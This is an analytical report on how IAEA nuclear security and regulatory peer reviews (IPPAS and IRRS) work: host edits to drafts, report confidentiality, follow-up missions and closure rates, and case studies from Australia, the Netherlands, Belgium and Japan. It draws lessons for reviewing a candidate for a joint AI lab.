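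Watching an exercise is better than reading a report of one, although the host may have chosen the date and the scenario. Reviewers should pay particular attention to exercises that the attackers won. If the operator then moved its guard posts and repeated the exercise, its process has probably caught a real problem. If the guards have won every exercise on record, reviewers should ask whether the scenarios were too easy.

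### The computer security module

IPPAS module 5 covers computers that support physical protection and those that create, process or store sensitive nuclear information. The IAEA does not intend the module as a comprehensive review of a facility's computer security. A thief can copy model weights over a network, but not plutonium, which is a big difference between AI and nuclear security.

According to the IAEA, attackers may aim to collect information for a later attack, disable or take over computers that safety or security depends on, or combine a computer attack with a physical break-in. For instance, an attacker who adds a false name to the badge database may be able to walk through the gate.

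Reviewers start with the state, asking whether national law protects sensitive information, whether the country's threat assessment includes computer attacks, and how the government passes warnings to the regulator and the sites. They also ask whether the regulator sets computer security requirements for operators, how well it protects its own systems, and whether its inspectors know enough to check the operators' systems. Finally, they look at who would respond to an attack and whether the government has practiced its plans. These questions would need little change for an AI review, since a state whose regulator cannot assess a data center has nobody in the country to notice when the center's security declines.

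At facilities, the team considers the computers used for alarms, cameras, entry gates, guard communications and material accounting, as well as the databases of security clearances and guard training. Every part of the review covers risk management, security culture, staff management, and the graded approach, which means giving the strongest protection to the systems whose compromise would do the most harm. The module then sets out ten narrower areas.

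| Area | What reviewers look for |
| --- | --- |
| Policy | Clear objectives, assigned responsibilities and a record of exceptions |
| Management | A computer security team with defined duties, filled posts and up-to-date training |
| Assets | An inventory that matches the equipment's real locations |
| Physical protection | Secure rooms, escorts for outsiders, and rules for portable devices and discarded equipment |
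| Operations | Network and data-flow diagrams, software updates and searches for vulnerabilities |
| Access control | Who can use each system, with what rights and from where |
| Acquisition, development and maintenance | Security requirements for suppliers, and tests before and after installation |
| Detection | Trained people who look for hidden intrusions |
| Incident management | Plans for reporting, investigating and containing an attack |
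| Continuity | Protected backups and tested recovery procedures |

For access control, reviewers ask how people obtain, change and lose access rights. They check whether staff have only the rights their jobs require, and whether the site divides sensitive duties among several people. They also ask who holds the encryption keys, which systems people can reach remotely, and why they need remote access. The site should cancel dismissed employees' accounts immediately. A reviewer could test this in an hour by picking ten people who left in the past year and asking to see when each account closed. The reviewer would learn far more from this than from the written policy, and the host would not have to disclose any secrets about its defenses.

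The team studies diagrams of the network's connections and data flows. Many sites divide their computers into zones, groups of systems with the same level of protection. Reviewers compare the zone plan with the equipment's real locations and ask whether the site has identified every path an attacker might take to the important systems. They look for network connections outside the secure area, such as those for cameras and card readers, and ask how the site finds unauthorized wireless devices. Following the cables of a few machines is also worthwhile because diagrams can be years out of date.

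The team examines suppliers because an attacker may tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. It asks whether contracts require secure programming and whether those requirements apply to subcontractors. It also checks how the site protects new equipment until it is installed, and what tests take place at the factory and afterwards. One good question in the module is whether these tests could reveal unknown attacks as well as known ones.

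The questions vary a lot in value. Reviewers may ask how long a computer waits before its password-protected screen saver comes on, which matters much less than whether an outside contractor can log in to the alarm system from home. They also ask whether the operator runs simulated attacks on its critical computers, but the module does not include attacks by the reviewers themselves. If the team gives the module 18 person-days and divides them equally among the state review, the four common subjects and the ten narrower areas, each gets only 1.2 person-days, so a good team would concentrate on a few of them.

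Another problem is that the module dates from 2014, and the IAEA's *Computer security techniques for nuclear facilities* (2021) has since replaced the guide that was its primary reference. A mission doesn't have to rely on the old guide, because the technical officer collects the current editions for the team, and the IAEA uses its computer security guidance as the benchmark in IPPAS missions. The nonprofit NTI (2026) lists information and computer security, insider threats and new technologies among the priorities for the current revision of the physical protection recommendations. For a closer look at a single site, a host could use a separate IAEA method, *Conducting Computer Security Assessments at Nuclear Facilities*.

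### The host's comments on the draft

Before the exit meeting, the IPPAS team discusses a working draft with the host's officials, who can correct misunderstandings and comment on wording "from a presentational standpoint," as the IAEA puts it. The team needs the host's agreement to include any photograph, diagram or drawing. At the exit meeting, the team leader presents the results and hands over a revised draft. The host then has four weeks to send one combined set of comments. The technical officer then completes the report in consultation with the team leader and sends it to the host.

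An IRRS host also checks a preliminary report during the mission and receives a final draft at the exit meeting. Its agencies then check the facts again, and the IAEA expects to finish the report within two months of receiving their comments. The IAEA notes that "usually findings are not changed at this stage," so if a host persuades a team to soften a finding, it probably does so before the exit meeting, when no outsider can see the drafts.

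In the invented case of the missed exercise, the host might produce a misfiled report showing that the last exercise took place 14 months ago rather than 26. The team should correct the date, but the recommendation stands because 14 months is still more than a year. The host might also prefer "did not hold an exercise" to "failed to hold an exercise," which would be a harmless change.

Suppose the host then proposes that the operator "consider further optimizing its exercise program." That wording would remove the yearly deadline and any mention of the police or the report to the regulator, even though it sounds like another change of tone. The team can test an edit by asking whether an official who reads only the edited sentence would know what to do and by when. The host might instead ask the team to turn the recommendation into a suggestion. The team leader would have a good reason to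 refuse, because the yearly exercise appears in the Nuclear Security Recommendations.

The rule on images is reasonable, since a photograph of a broken fence would also help an intruder. But a photograph is harder to dismiss than a written description, so a team that cannot use one should describe the fault and its location precisely. An entry review could also keep the working draft with the final report and mark each change as a correction of fact or a change of wording. The members could then see whether a candidate had persuaded the team to drop a finding.

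## Who sees the report

The host state decides who reads the final report of an IPPAS or IRRS mission, but the IAEA's rules set opposite defaults for the two services.

### Two confidentiality rules

Under its 2014 guidelines, the IAEA classes every IPPAS report as "highly confidential." It gives one copy to the host and keeps one for future work with that host. Only staff who need the report for their work may handle it, and the agency gives no part of it to third parties without the host government's express permission. A state that lends a reviewer has no right to see the report, and it shouldn't learn much from the reviewer, who signs a confidentiality undertaking and takes home no sensitive notes.

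The IAEA encourages hosts of IRRS missions to publish their reports "in the interest of openness," and many do. The Netherlands, for example, released the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to The Netherlands* from its November 2014 mission. The agency's IRRS page links to the public reports but gives no total to compare with the 149 missions from 2006 to 2024, so the share of hosts that publish is uncertain.

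The difference makes sense given what the reports contain. If an IRRS team finds that a regulator has too few inspectors for hospital X-ray machines, publishing this may embarrass the government but won't help a thief. But an IPPAS team may find that a particular door has no alarm, and publishing that could help a thief. The Netherlands hosted both kinds of mission in 2023. It planned to publish the full safety report, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA team completes Dutch regulatory review*, but released only a summary of the security report.

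### The IPPAS reports that became public

At least four of the 63 states that had hosted an IPPAS mission by the end of 2024, or about 6 percent, have published all or part of a report. Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant (2016), in *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews*, name the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), which regulates nuclear security in Australia, has published two reports. That makes at least five reports published in full or in part, from 108 missions.

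| Mission | What the public can read | What the government removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands, 2012 | The summary and the chapters on national rules | The chapters on five nuclear sites, the list of findings and the list of reviewers |
| Australia, 2013 | The whole report, with gaps | Building numbers, details of networks, fences and alarms, and most reviewers' names |
| Canada, 2015 | The report, with gaps | Passages that the regulator considered sensitive |
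| Australia, 2017 | The report, with gaps | Information that could harm the security of material or sites |
| Netherlands, 2023 | A summary | The body of the report |

The two main methods of removal have quite different effects. In the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Mission Report* on Australia, the government blanked out words and passages but left the numbered findings in place. A reader can count nine recommendations and 24 suggestions and see that none is missing. (ASNO's own web page gives 23 suggestions, an error that outsiders can catch only because the report is public.)

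The Dutch government instead cut off the IAEA's 2012 *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Follow-up Mission Report* at page 25, just before the chapters on individual sites. The released pages contain only four of the team's 14 new recommendations and eight of its 37 new suggestions.

### A press release and the report behind it

After most missions, the public gets only a press release. The IAEA issued one on the last day of its 2013 mission to Australia. That mission's report was also published, and it contains information that the press release left out.

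| Subject | Press release | Published report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings | "Some recommendations and suggestions" | Nine recommendations, 24 suggestions and eight good practices |
| National rules | The team reviewed them | The government had issued no regulations on the security of nuclear material |
| Enforcement | Not mentioned | Neither of the two main laws allowed anyone to prosecute the reactor's operator |
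| Regulator | The team met its officials | Two people regulated nuclear security |
| Reactor site | "A number of good practices" | Some possible routes into two buildings lacked intrusion detection |

In its press release, the IAEA (2013) said the team had concluded that Australian nuclear security "has long been of a high standard." This may well have been fair. The missing regulations mattered less than they might seem to, because the regulator put security conditions in each operator's permit. Nobody could prosecute the operator because it was a government body, but the authorities could still revoke its permit.

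The finding on staff is more worrying. Officials had told the team that the regulator had enough people, but the reviewers found that important documents from the operator were waiting too long for approval, and that when one of the two employees was absent, the other had to do all the work. They suggested that the government examine staffing levels. An outsider who read only the press release would not know that the team had reason to doubt what officials had told it.

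The press release also left out evidence in Australia's favor that would reassure another government far more than general praise would. The site held exercises at least three times a year to test its guards and response forces, including some mock attacks. It had also surveyed about 500 staff on their attitudes to security and measured an improvement a year later.

General praise also varies little between hosts. The IAEA announced in 2013 that Australian nuclear security had been "significantly enhanced in recent years," and a Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission press release used the same phrase about Canada (CNSC 2015). In spring 2016 the commission released the Canadian report, with sensitive passages removed, and a statement titled *International Atomic Energy Agency mission concludes that Canada has a mature and well established nuclear security regime* (2016). The team that returned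 to Australia in 2017 also found a "mature and well-established nuclear security regime," according to the IAEA's *Follow-up Mission Report*. This praise may all be accurate, but readers can't use it to rank the two countries or to distinguish either from a weaker host whose reviewers were being polite.

### Governments' summaries and the Good Practices Database

Governments also give their own accounts of the results, sometimes more favorable than the reviewers'. In the summary of the 2012 Dutch report, the team warned that the Petten Research Centre, which held highly enriched uranium, did not yet meet international recommendations and fell "short of national regulatory requirements." The team called for urgent action.

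That September the economics minister, M.J.M. Verhagen, wrote to parliament about the mission in a letter issued by his ministry's energy directorate, *Rapport IPPAS-missie, toetsing beveiligingspakketten nucleaire installaties en eindrapport Europese stresstest Security* (2012). He wrote that the Netherlands met international standards and that the government had withheld details about individual sites for security reasons. He did not mention Petten. The warning about Petten was in the part of the report that the government released, so secrecy does not explain why he left it out.

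Petten may have improved in the seven months since the visit. Verhagen also told parliament that every nuclear site now had an approved security plan. But an approved plan could include measures the operator had not yet taken, so approval did not show that a site had fixed its problems.

The Dutch government later summarized the same mission for other states in its *National Progress Report* for the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. It said the team had concluded that appropriate protection measures "are in place at nuclear facilities," but the team had written that they "are in place or are being developed." Anyone deciding whether to trust the Netherlands with nuclear material would have wanted to know about the measures still in development.

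The IAEA has a more systematic way of sharing results, but it covers only good practices. It set up the IPPAS Good Practices Database in 2016 and adds an entry only if the host agrees. By May 2025 the database contained more than 500 practices, according to the IAEA, and only states' designated official contacts could use it. In 2023 the agency also made 100 good practices public in a booklet, *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*.

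The database can give a security manager ideas, but it is much less useful for judging a state, because an excellent practice at one site doesn't show how secure the others are. The 2012 Dutch mission identified six good practices, including some at the Borssele power plant. If the Netherlands had agreed to share all six, other states' officials could have read about them in the database without learning that Petten fell short.

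### Arguments over secrecy

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that attackers could use a list of weaknesses. Even details that seem harmless can be dangerous in combination. For example, separate pages might show that a building has no outside camera, how long the guards take to reach it, and which material is inside.

Nilsson and colleagues reply that this justifies protecting only part of the report. They argue that the national part of a review deals mostly with principles, procedures and regulatory requirements, very little of which is confidential. The IAEA's *Summary 2023 IPPAS-mission in The Netherlands* supports this argument. In it, the team noted that international missions "generally do not have access to sensitive information." Publishing a report cannot reveal the guards' response times if the reviewers never learned them.

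Separating the harmless parts of a report from the dangerous ones is still difficult. In the 2013 Australian report, the government blanked out the numbers of the two buildings that needed better intrusion detection. But it left one recommendation almost intact, including the fact that the building was the site's radiopharmaceutical production facility. This may have done little harm, because most of the findings about the site had been dealt with by September 2016, according to ASNO's *2013 IAEA IPPAS mission to Australia*. It would have been a more serious mistake in a report published a month after the visit.

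A second argument for secrecy is that it makes hosts more candid. A site manager may tell a foreign colleague that the alarm system keeps failing, but not if the remark could appear in a newspaper or reach a minister in another country. Reviewers might also soften a finding if publishing it would embarrass their hosts.

Australia's experience suggests that a host can publish its reports without reducing the review to a formality. It released its 2013 report, then hosted another team in 2017 and released that report too. The second team still made four recommendations and 15 suggestions.

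However, these hosts could decide whether to publish after they knew the results. In Canada, a CNSC (2016) presentation on the findings included a proposal to release the report with "minor redaction of sensitive information." Officials may speak quite freely if they know the government can keep a bad report secret, even if it later publishes a good one. Mandatory publication would remove this protection, so the voluntary cases are weak evidence of how candid hosts would be under such a rule. They are also weak evidence about hosts with worse results, because governments are probably more willing to publish reports that make them look good.

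The main argument against secrecy is that other states cannot tell a good result from a bad one. Nilsson and colleagues observe that press releases usually contain no findings, so outsiders learn nothing substantive about how well a country's security regime works.

An outsider may learn little from a favorable press release. Suppose half of all hosts have good security, and nine in ten of these receive a favorable press release. Suppose eight in ten hosts with poor security also receive one, because review teams are polite and announcements are short. The chance that a host with a favorable press release has good security is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 percent, compared with 50 percent before the outsider read the release.

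Keeping IPPAS reports confidential makes sense for an advisory service, but it does not help a government that has to decide whether to share secrets with the host. Defenders of secrecy can argue that IPPAS exists mainly to advise the host, not to inform other states, and that a confidential report is more useful if it leads the host to fix a security weakness that a public one would lead it to hide.

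The IAEA's rules also allow a host to show its report privately to any government it wants to reassure. But the host chooses who sees the report, which pages they see and when. It could show an ally the flattering chapter on its newest site and leave out the one on its oldest. Private disclosure would be more convincing if the IAEA, with the host's permission, sent the complete report directly to the other government.

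### Ways to disclose part of a report

States can publish a redacted report, agree before the mission on what a summary will contain, or show the findings to a closed group of governments. Each option would give outsiders more information than a press release does, and a host could combine them.

**Redacted reports.** The Australian method of blanking out details is better than the Dutch method of removing whole chapters, because readers can see how many findings there are and roughly what they concern. The weakness is that the host decides what to remove, so the team leader could check that it removed only details an attacker could use and did not hide a finding because it was embarrassing.

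A government could also publish the report in stages, releasing findings about national law immediately and findings about a site once the operator had fixed the problem. But the weaknesses that a host failed to fix would then stay secret the longest, and those are the ones other states most need to know about. A possible compromise is to publish the number of unresolved findings every year without describing them.

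**Summaries agreed in advance.** Nilsson and colleagues propose a template for what states disclose after an IPPAS mission, so that they can share much more while protecting truly sensitive information. The Dutch government published a summary of its October 2023 mission on its website, Rijksoverheid, in March 2024. The summary shows how much a government can release without describing physical security measures such as fences.

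In the summary, the team lists seven topics for improvement. It found, for instance, that the agreement under which Dutch police would provide armed response at nuclear sites was outdated. It also advised the government to consider whether armed responders from outside the sites could arrive fast enough to stop an attack, and recommended that the regulator check whether it had enough staff and money. An outsider could ask the Dutch government about any of these a year later, but the summary omits the number of recommendations and does not link the weaknesses to particular sites.

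A template would work best if the host accepted it before the team arrived, because the host could not then drop a question after seeing the answer. The template could include questions about which modules and sites the team reviewed, how many findings of each class it made, how many earlier findings remained open, and whether any site fell below national requirements. In 2012 the Dutch government would have had to answer yes to the last question. It could have done so without naming Petten or explaining what was wrong there, and parliament would have known to ask for more.

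A host could let a few governments read the full findings without making them public. The Good Practices Database already limits access to official contacts, though it covers only strengths. The IAEA could share weaknesses in the same way without a new confidentiality rule, because its existing rule lets it pass on a report with the host's permission. A host could give that permission before the mission, for a named group of states, and agree not to withdraw it if the results were bad.

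For a joint AI lab, the natural readers would be some or all of its members. They would get much better evidence than the public, but the candidate would have to trust every one of them. If ten governments each had five readers, fifty more people would know the candidate's weaknesses, and some of those governments might spy on it. The group could reduce the risk by having people read the report in a supervised room and by leaving out building names, network addresses and the number of guards. Members rarely need such details to judge whether a weakness is serious, but they do need to know what kind of attacker could exploit it, what that attacker could steal, and whether the candidate has fixed it.

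## Follow-up missions and what gets fixed

A host is free to ignore the report it receives. Under the IAEA's 2013 IRRS guidelines, the decision to act on a team's advice "lies entirely with the relevant authorities of the country concerned." A follow-up mission, usually shorter than the first, checks what the host did about the earlier findings, but it takes place only if the host requests it.

### Help between the visits

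After an IRRS mission, the host updates the action plan from its self-assessment to cover the team's recommendations and suggestions. In its IPPAS guidelines, the IAEA expects states to deal with most findings on their own, but some hosts need money or skills from abroad. Once the report has arrived, either the host or the agency can propose a meeting to discuss help, which may include:

- training regulators and site staff to design and analyze physical protection
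- drafting laws, regulations and site procedures
- writing or revising the design basis threat
- upgrading protection at a site or during transport
- advice on how to measure whether the protection works
- fellowships and study visits to other countries
- further IPPAS missions on other modules

The host can also get help directly from another state. It can add the work to its Integrated Nuclear Security Support Plan, which sets out the country's security needs and the assistance it will receive. An IRRS host can ask for similar help with safety, including expert visits and inspection equipment.

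This help is most useful when a host lacks know-how. If a small regulator has nobody who can write rules for hospital radiation sources, the IAEA can help it write them within months. But the agency can't make a parliament vote on a law, and it won't pay inspectors' salaries for the next twenty years.

The help also creates a conflict of interest. If IAEA staff helped write a regulation, a review team that the IAEA later organizes is partly judging the agency's own work. The outside experts on the team reduce this problem, but a joint AI lab would do better to have different people help and judge a candidate.

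### The return visit

The IAEA recommends a follow-up three to five years after an IPPAS mission and two to four years after an IRRS mission. An IRRS host should request the follow-up at least nine months ahead. According to the 2013 guidelines, two years give the host time to make significant progress, but the follow-up may be less effective after four years. Some hosts take longer, including the United Kingdom, which hosted its follow-up in January 2024, four years and three months after the first mission, and Spain, which waited more than six years.

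The same experts return for the follow-up mission where possible. They remember what they saw and what they meant by their findings. But they may find it awkward to tell officials they know well that little has changed, or to admit that their own advice was poor. Adding a few experts who were not on the first team would help.

Two months before the visit, an IRRS host sends the team its own verdict on the status of each finding, along with a new self-assessment and a progress report on its action plan. An IPPAS host provides the original report and information on what it has done since. The IPPAS guidelines then tell the team to ask:

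1. Has the host addressed every recommendation and suggestion, for example with new laws or protection measures?
2. What changes has it already made?
3. Did anyone evaluate those changes, and how?
4. Has physical protection become more effective overall?
5. What difficulties came up, and how did the host resolve them?
6. Does it have a plan to keep improving?
7. Which difficulties remain, and how will it deal with them?

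The third question is probably the most revealing. If a site has installed a new fence sensor, the reviewers should ask whether anyone has tried to crawl under it. Other governments would most like an answer to the fourth question, but a team that doesn't know the design basis threat or the guards' response times can answer it only roughly.

The team also considers changes in the threat, the law, the technology and the nuclear program since the first visit, along with any security incidents. A host can fix every finding and still need further improvements, for example if its government now expects better-armed attackers.

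Hosts can also add new topics to follow-up missions. India's 12-day follow-up to its 2015 IRRS mission also covered radiation sources in research, industry, medicine and agriculture, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA team completes Indian regulatory review*. Switzerland's five-module IPPAS visit, a follow-up to a 2018 mission, included radioactive material for the first time, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Adding a topic is efficient because the experts are already there, but it leaves less time to check old findings.

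### Closing a finding

Under the 2013 IRRS guidelines, a follow-up team can leave each recommendation or suggestion open, close it, or close it "on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective completion." In exceptional cases, the team can also amend one that no longer applies, for example because the government has merged two regulators.

Under the third verdict, a team can close a finding before the host has finished the work. Suppose a first mission finds that a regulator has 12 inspectors and needs 20. If the regulator has hired and trained eight more by the time the team returns, the finding is closed. If it has hired only three but the finance ministry has approved the other five posts, the team may still close the finding because it is confident the rest will follow. If a new government freezes hiring six months later, the finding will remain closed even though the regulator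 is five inspectors short.

The IAEA replaced these guidelines in 2018, but teams still use the third verdict. Nuclear Engineering International's *Spain advances nuclear safety framework* reported that 12 recommendations and 20 suggestions from Spain's 2018 mission were either fully closed or closed on progress and confidence. It did not give the number in each group, which an outsider would need.

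There is a good case for the third verdict, because some laws take five years to pass and a host that has done everything it can shouldn't get the same mark as one that has done nothing. But the 2013 guidelines do not appear to require anyone to check later that the host finished the work. A joint AI lab could keep the verdict but set a deadline, and automatically reopen the finding if the candidate missed it. For any weakness that would let someone steal the model weights, the lab could also refuse to accept a plan in place of a fix, since a theft might happen before the work was done.

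In the IAEA's reviews of nuclear power plants, called OSART missions, the reported success rate depends heavily on whether it includes issues that are only partly fixed. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reported that operators had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, more than 95 percent of issues by the time of the follow-up. At the Tihange 3 reactor in Belgium, a team made 14 recommendations and suggestions in spring 2023. When experts returned in October 2024, they judged that the plant had resolved ten and made satisfactory progress on the other four. That is a rate of 100 percent if both categories count, and 71 percent if only resolved issues do.

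### The 85 percent closure rate

The IAEA's analysis of IRRS missions from 2018 to 2022 includes 14 follow-ups. The follow-up teams reviewed 669 recommendations and suggestions and closed just under 85 percent of them. That left about 100 open, an average of about seven per host out of about 48.

States varied widely around the average, closing between 50 and 98 percent of their findings. Only four closed more than 90 percent. A host with 48 findings would have 24 still open at the lowest rate and one at the highest.

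The IAEA lists the main subjects of the findings that stayed open:

| Who has to act | What stayed open |
| --- | --- |
| Parliament and government | Passing nuclear laws and regulations that match IAEA standards; setting national safety policy; providing for decommissioning and radioactive waste |
| Those who control the budget | Giving regulators enough money and staff |
| Several agencies together | Coordinating their work so that there are no gaps or conflicting rules; building and keeping expertise |
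| The regulator itself | Introducing a management system; improving the inspection program |

The left-hand column divides the work only roughly, since a regulator may write some regulations itself and a government may have to help with training. But much of the unfinished work clearly depends on people the regulator cannot command. A regulator can rewrite its inspection manual in a few months, whereas a new law may need a minister's support, a place on the parliamentary calendar and a majority.

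Some of these subjects are also among the most common in IRRS findings, so we would expect many findings on them to remain open even if they were no harder to fix than others. Closure rates for each subject would show whether these subjects are harder to fix, but the IAEA does not give them.

Of the IAEA's review services, IPPAS most resembles an AI security review, but there appears to be no published closure rate for it, so outsiders know less about its results than about those of the other services.

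### Belgium's follow-up in March 2026

Belgium hosted its first IRRS mission in 2013 and a follow-up in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgium committed to nuclear safety, says IAEA*. A second full mission in June 2023 produced 17 recommendations and 15 suggestions. The team was concerned, among other things, about whether the regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), would have enough money and expertise. The trade news service NucNet reported that the team wanted the government to decide on energy policy and funding in time for FANC to do its job "under any circumstances."

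The team returned from 23 to 27 March 2026. The IAEA's statement, reprinted in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Mission Recognizes Belgium's Continued Commitment to Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2026), lists six experts, from Canada, Hungary, Morocco, Portugal, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and three IAEA staff. Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian regulator, who had also presented the draft report in 2023, led the team. Over five days, the six experts had 30 person-days, slightly less than one for each of the 32 findings, and that time also had to cover meetings and drafting a report.

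The experts interviewed staff at FANC and its technical subsidiary, Bel V, and reviewed documents. The statement does not mention visits to reactors or hospitals. The team closed 14 of the 15 suggestions but only eight of the 17 recommendations, which are the more important findings. It still concluded that Belgium had addressed the findings "in a systematic manner" and made significant improvements.

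Both conclusions could be right, because a government can work through recommendations methodically and still be far from finishing them. But someone who read only the headline would probably not guess that nine were still open. The IAEA deserves credit for including the numbers, as it left comparable figures out of its 2013 press release on Australia.

The statement does not name the nine open recommendations, but funding is probably among them. Belgium also belongs to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty whose members review one another's national reports. The treaty's *Country Review Report for Belgium* (2026), which a group of 14 states agreed by consensus, lists FANC's future funding as a problem unsolved since the previous review meeting. A 1994 law allows the state to give FANC grants, but the government still had to work out how.

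FANC had made more progress on expertise, the other half of the 2023 concern. The team praised the regulator's staffing plan and its systematic training for all employees. FANC could do much of this work itself, but it depended on the government for the grants.

Meanwhile, FANC's job had changed because Belgium had repealed its law ending nuclear power by 2025 and allowed its last two working reactors to run until 2035. FANC now has to oversee those two and the dismantling of five others, and it may have to license new ones. A budget that looked adequate in 2023 might be too small today, so before closing a finding about money, reviewers would need to re-estimate the workload as well as check that the promised sum had arrived.

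One of the successes the team listed was still partly a plan. The 2023 mission had raised concerns about occupational safety, and FANC had since won the employment ministry's support for better protection of pregnant and breastfeeding workers. According to the IAEA, this "led to planned coordinated actions." The agreement is progress, but it won't make pregnant hospital workers safer until FANC and the ministry carry it out.

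It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the mission. Between 2022 and 2025, FANC turned some of its guidance into binding rules, and a royal decree of June 2024 set out a new emergency plan. Belgium might have made these changes anyway. That uncertainty matters for judging whether the IAEA's missions are worth their cost, but much less for an entry review, where the members mainly need to know whether a weakness is gone.

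### Why the rate overstates success

A closure rate includes only states that ask for a follow-up. Of the 63 IPPAS missions by 2014, 15 were follow-ups. Fewer than a third of the other 48 had therefore led to one, though some hosts had not yet had time.

The IAEA does not appear to have published a newer count of IPPAS follow-ups, but its totals give an upper limit. The 108 missions by the end of 2024 went to 63 states, so at most 45 were return visits. Some return visits cover new sites or modules and are not follow-ups. By 2014, 15 of the 23 return visits had been follow-ups. If that proportion has held, about 29 of the 108 missions, or 27 percent, were follow-ups, and their share of all missions would have hardly changed in ten years.

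IRRS hosts seem to do better at requesting follow-ups. Between 2018 and 2022 there were 14 follow-ups and 24 initial missions. The two groups involve different states, so dividing one by the other would not give an exact follow-up rate, but the counts suggest that a substantial minority of hosts may never ask for a second visit.

Leaving out states that never ask for a follow-up could make the published closure rate much too high. Suppose 20 states each receive 48 findings. Fourteen ask for a follow-up and have closed 85 percent of their findings, while the six that never ask have closed only 40 percent. The published rate would be 85 percent, but the true rate for all 20 would be (14 × 85 + 6 × 40) / 20, or about 72 percent. The 40 percent is invented, and some states may skip the follow-up because they are short of staff or have already fixed everything. But a host that has done very little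 has an obvious reason not to invite the team back, and one that is behind schedule can wait until its results look better.

The rate also gives every finding the same weight, and comparing Belgium with the United Kingdom shows why this is a problem. The British figures come from World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*.

| | Belgium, 2026 | United Kingdom, 2024 |
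| --- | --- | --- |
| Time since the first visit | 2 years 9 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Recommendations closed | 8 of 17 (47%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| Suggestions closed | 14 of 15 (93%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| All findings closed | 22 of 32 (69%) | 29 of 43 (67%) |
| Closure rate if a recommendation counts three times as much | 58% | 74% |

Belgium has a slightly higher overall rate, but the United Kingdom closed far more of its recommendations. If each recommendation counts as much as three suggestions, the British rate is 16 percentage points higher. The choice of three is arbitrary, and the United Kingdom also had 18 more months. This method still treats all recommendations as equal, although one might concern a missing definition in a regulation and another a regulator that cannot afford inspectors.

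Governments can choose to highlight the more flattering figure. The UK government's web page *Nuclear and radiological safety* (2024) states that 19 of 24 recommendations were closed but omits the lower figure for suggestions. The government published the full follow-up report on the same page, so readers could find the rest.

New problems do not lower the closure rate either. The team in the United Kingdom made four new recommendations and two new suggestions. It found that some regulators could not recruit and keep enough specialists and inspectors, which was affecting their work, and that they might need to reform pay. With 14 old findings still open, the country had 20 to deal with after the visit, a better guide to the remaining work than the 67 percent closure rate.

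Finally, teams often close findings on the basis of documents. For an IRRS follow-up, the main written evidence is the host's own account of its progress. Reviewers are supposed to check it through interviews and direct observation, but they can't always do so in person. Lithuania's follow-up to its 2016 mission lasted 17 days and took place entirely online, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes virtual mission to assess safety in Lithuania*. In a remote review, the host controls where the camera points, and although reviewers can still read a new regulation, they would find it much harder to judge whether a guard knows how to respond to an alarm.

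Documents may also improve before daily practice does. In August 2026, World Nuclear News reported on a follow-up mission to the Philippines' small training reactor, under the IAEA's separate service for research reactors. The team leader saw progress in organization and safety documentation but wanted more work on the operating programs. The reactor's safety committee and the maintenance procedures for safety equipment still needed improvement, and the team made a new recommendation.

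A returning team could guard against this by picking, without warning, a few findings that the host considers closed and asking to see the improvements at work. The sample should include some findings that an earlier team closed based on a plan, because nobody else may have checked whether the host carried out the plan.

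## Serious weaknesses that reviews missed or failed to change

A host can close most of a mission's findings and still have a dangerous weakness. The reviewers may not have looked at it, may have looked without recognizing it, or may have warned a host that did nothing. All three happened in Japan, where an IRRS mission reviewed the nuclear regulator less than four years before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. The mission's report is public, so outsiders can compare it with what went wrong.

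### The 2007 mission to Japan

From 25 to 30 June 2007, ten experts from nine countries visited the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which then regulated Japan's nuclear power plants. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led the team. A smaller group had spent four days in Japan that February checking the self-assessment and choosing topics. Japan limited the mission to power plants and left out radiation protection, though NISA also asked the team to look at its public information work. The eight subjects the team reviewed did not include emergency preparedness.

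The experts spent most of the week in Tokyo, listening to and discussing presentations by Japanese officials. On Thursday, four of the ten traveled to the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power plant and observed an inspection. The team therefore spent four person-days seeing a plant firsthand, including travel. NISA received the draft report at lunchtime on Friday.

The team made ten recommendations and 18 suggestions and recorded 17 good practices, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007). It praised Japan's comprehensive legal framework, NISA's clear licensing standards and its thorough investigations of major incidents. It also listed five matters that deserved high priority:

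- clarifying how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a second body that rechecked NISA's licensing reviews
- paying more attention to human and organizational causes of accidents
- planning for future staffing needs
- building frank but formal relations with the industry
- completing NISA's management system

This was mostly sensible advice. But the list left out two weaknesses that the report describes elsewhere and that look much more serious today. Inspectors could not inspect plants whenever they wanted, and Japan had no legal requirements for dealing with severe accidents.

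### NISA's independence

NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Under the IAEA's safety requirements, a regulator had to be "effectively independent" of organizations that promote nuclear technology. The team concluded that NISA met this test. It noted that the law required the minister to put safety first in any conflict, and merely suggested that future legislation could reflect NISA's independence more clearly.

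The same report contains good reasons to doubt that conclusion. The minister signed the reactor licenses. Some of NISA's staff were career officials whom the ministry had recruited from university and could move to its other departments after about three years. An official who expects to return to a ministry that promotes nuclear power might well hesitate to shut down a reactor. The team discussed these rotations, but it treated them as a possible loss of expertise and suggested a different schedule.

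The reviewers also had the impression that NISA tended to "direct and overrule" the operators instead of listening to them, and suggested that the two sides build more trust. Claims Journal reported in 2016 that government, parliamentary and private investigations had blamed the accident partly on collusion between regulators and the nuclear industry. Someone who relied on the 2007 report would have expected nearly the opposite problem, though the two descriptions could both be accurate, because a regulator can be overbearing about paperwork and still give way on expensive safety improvements.

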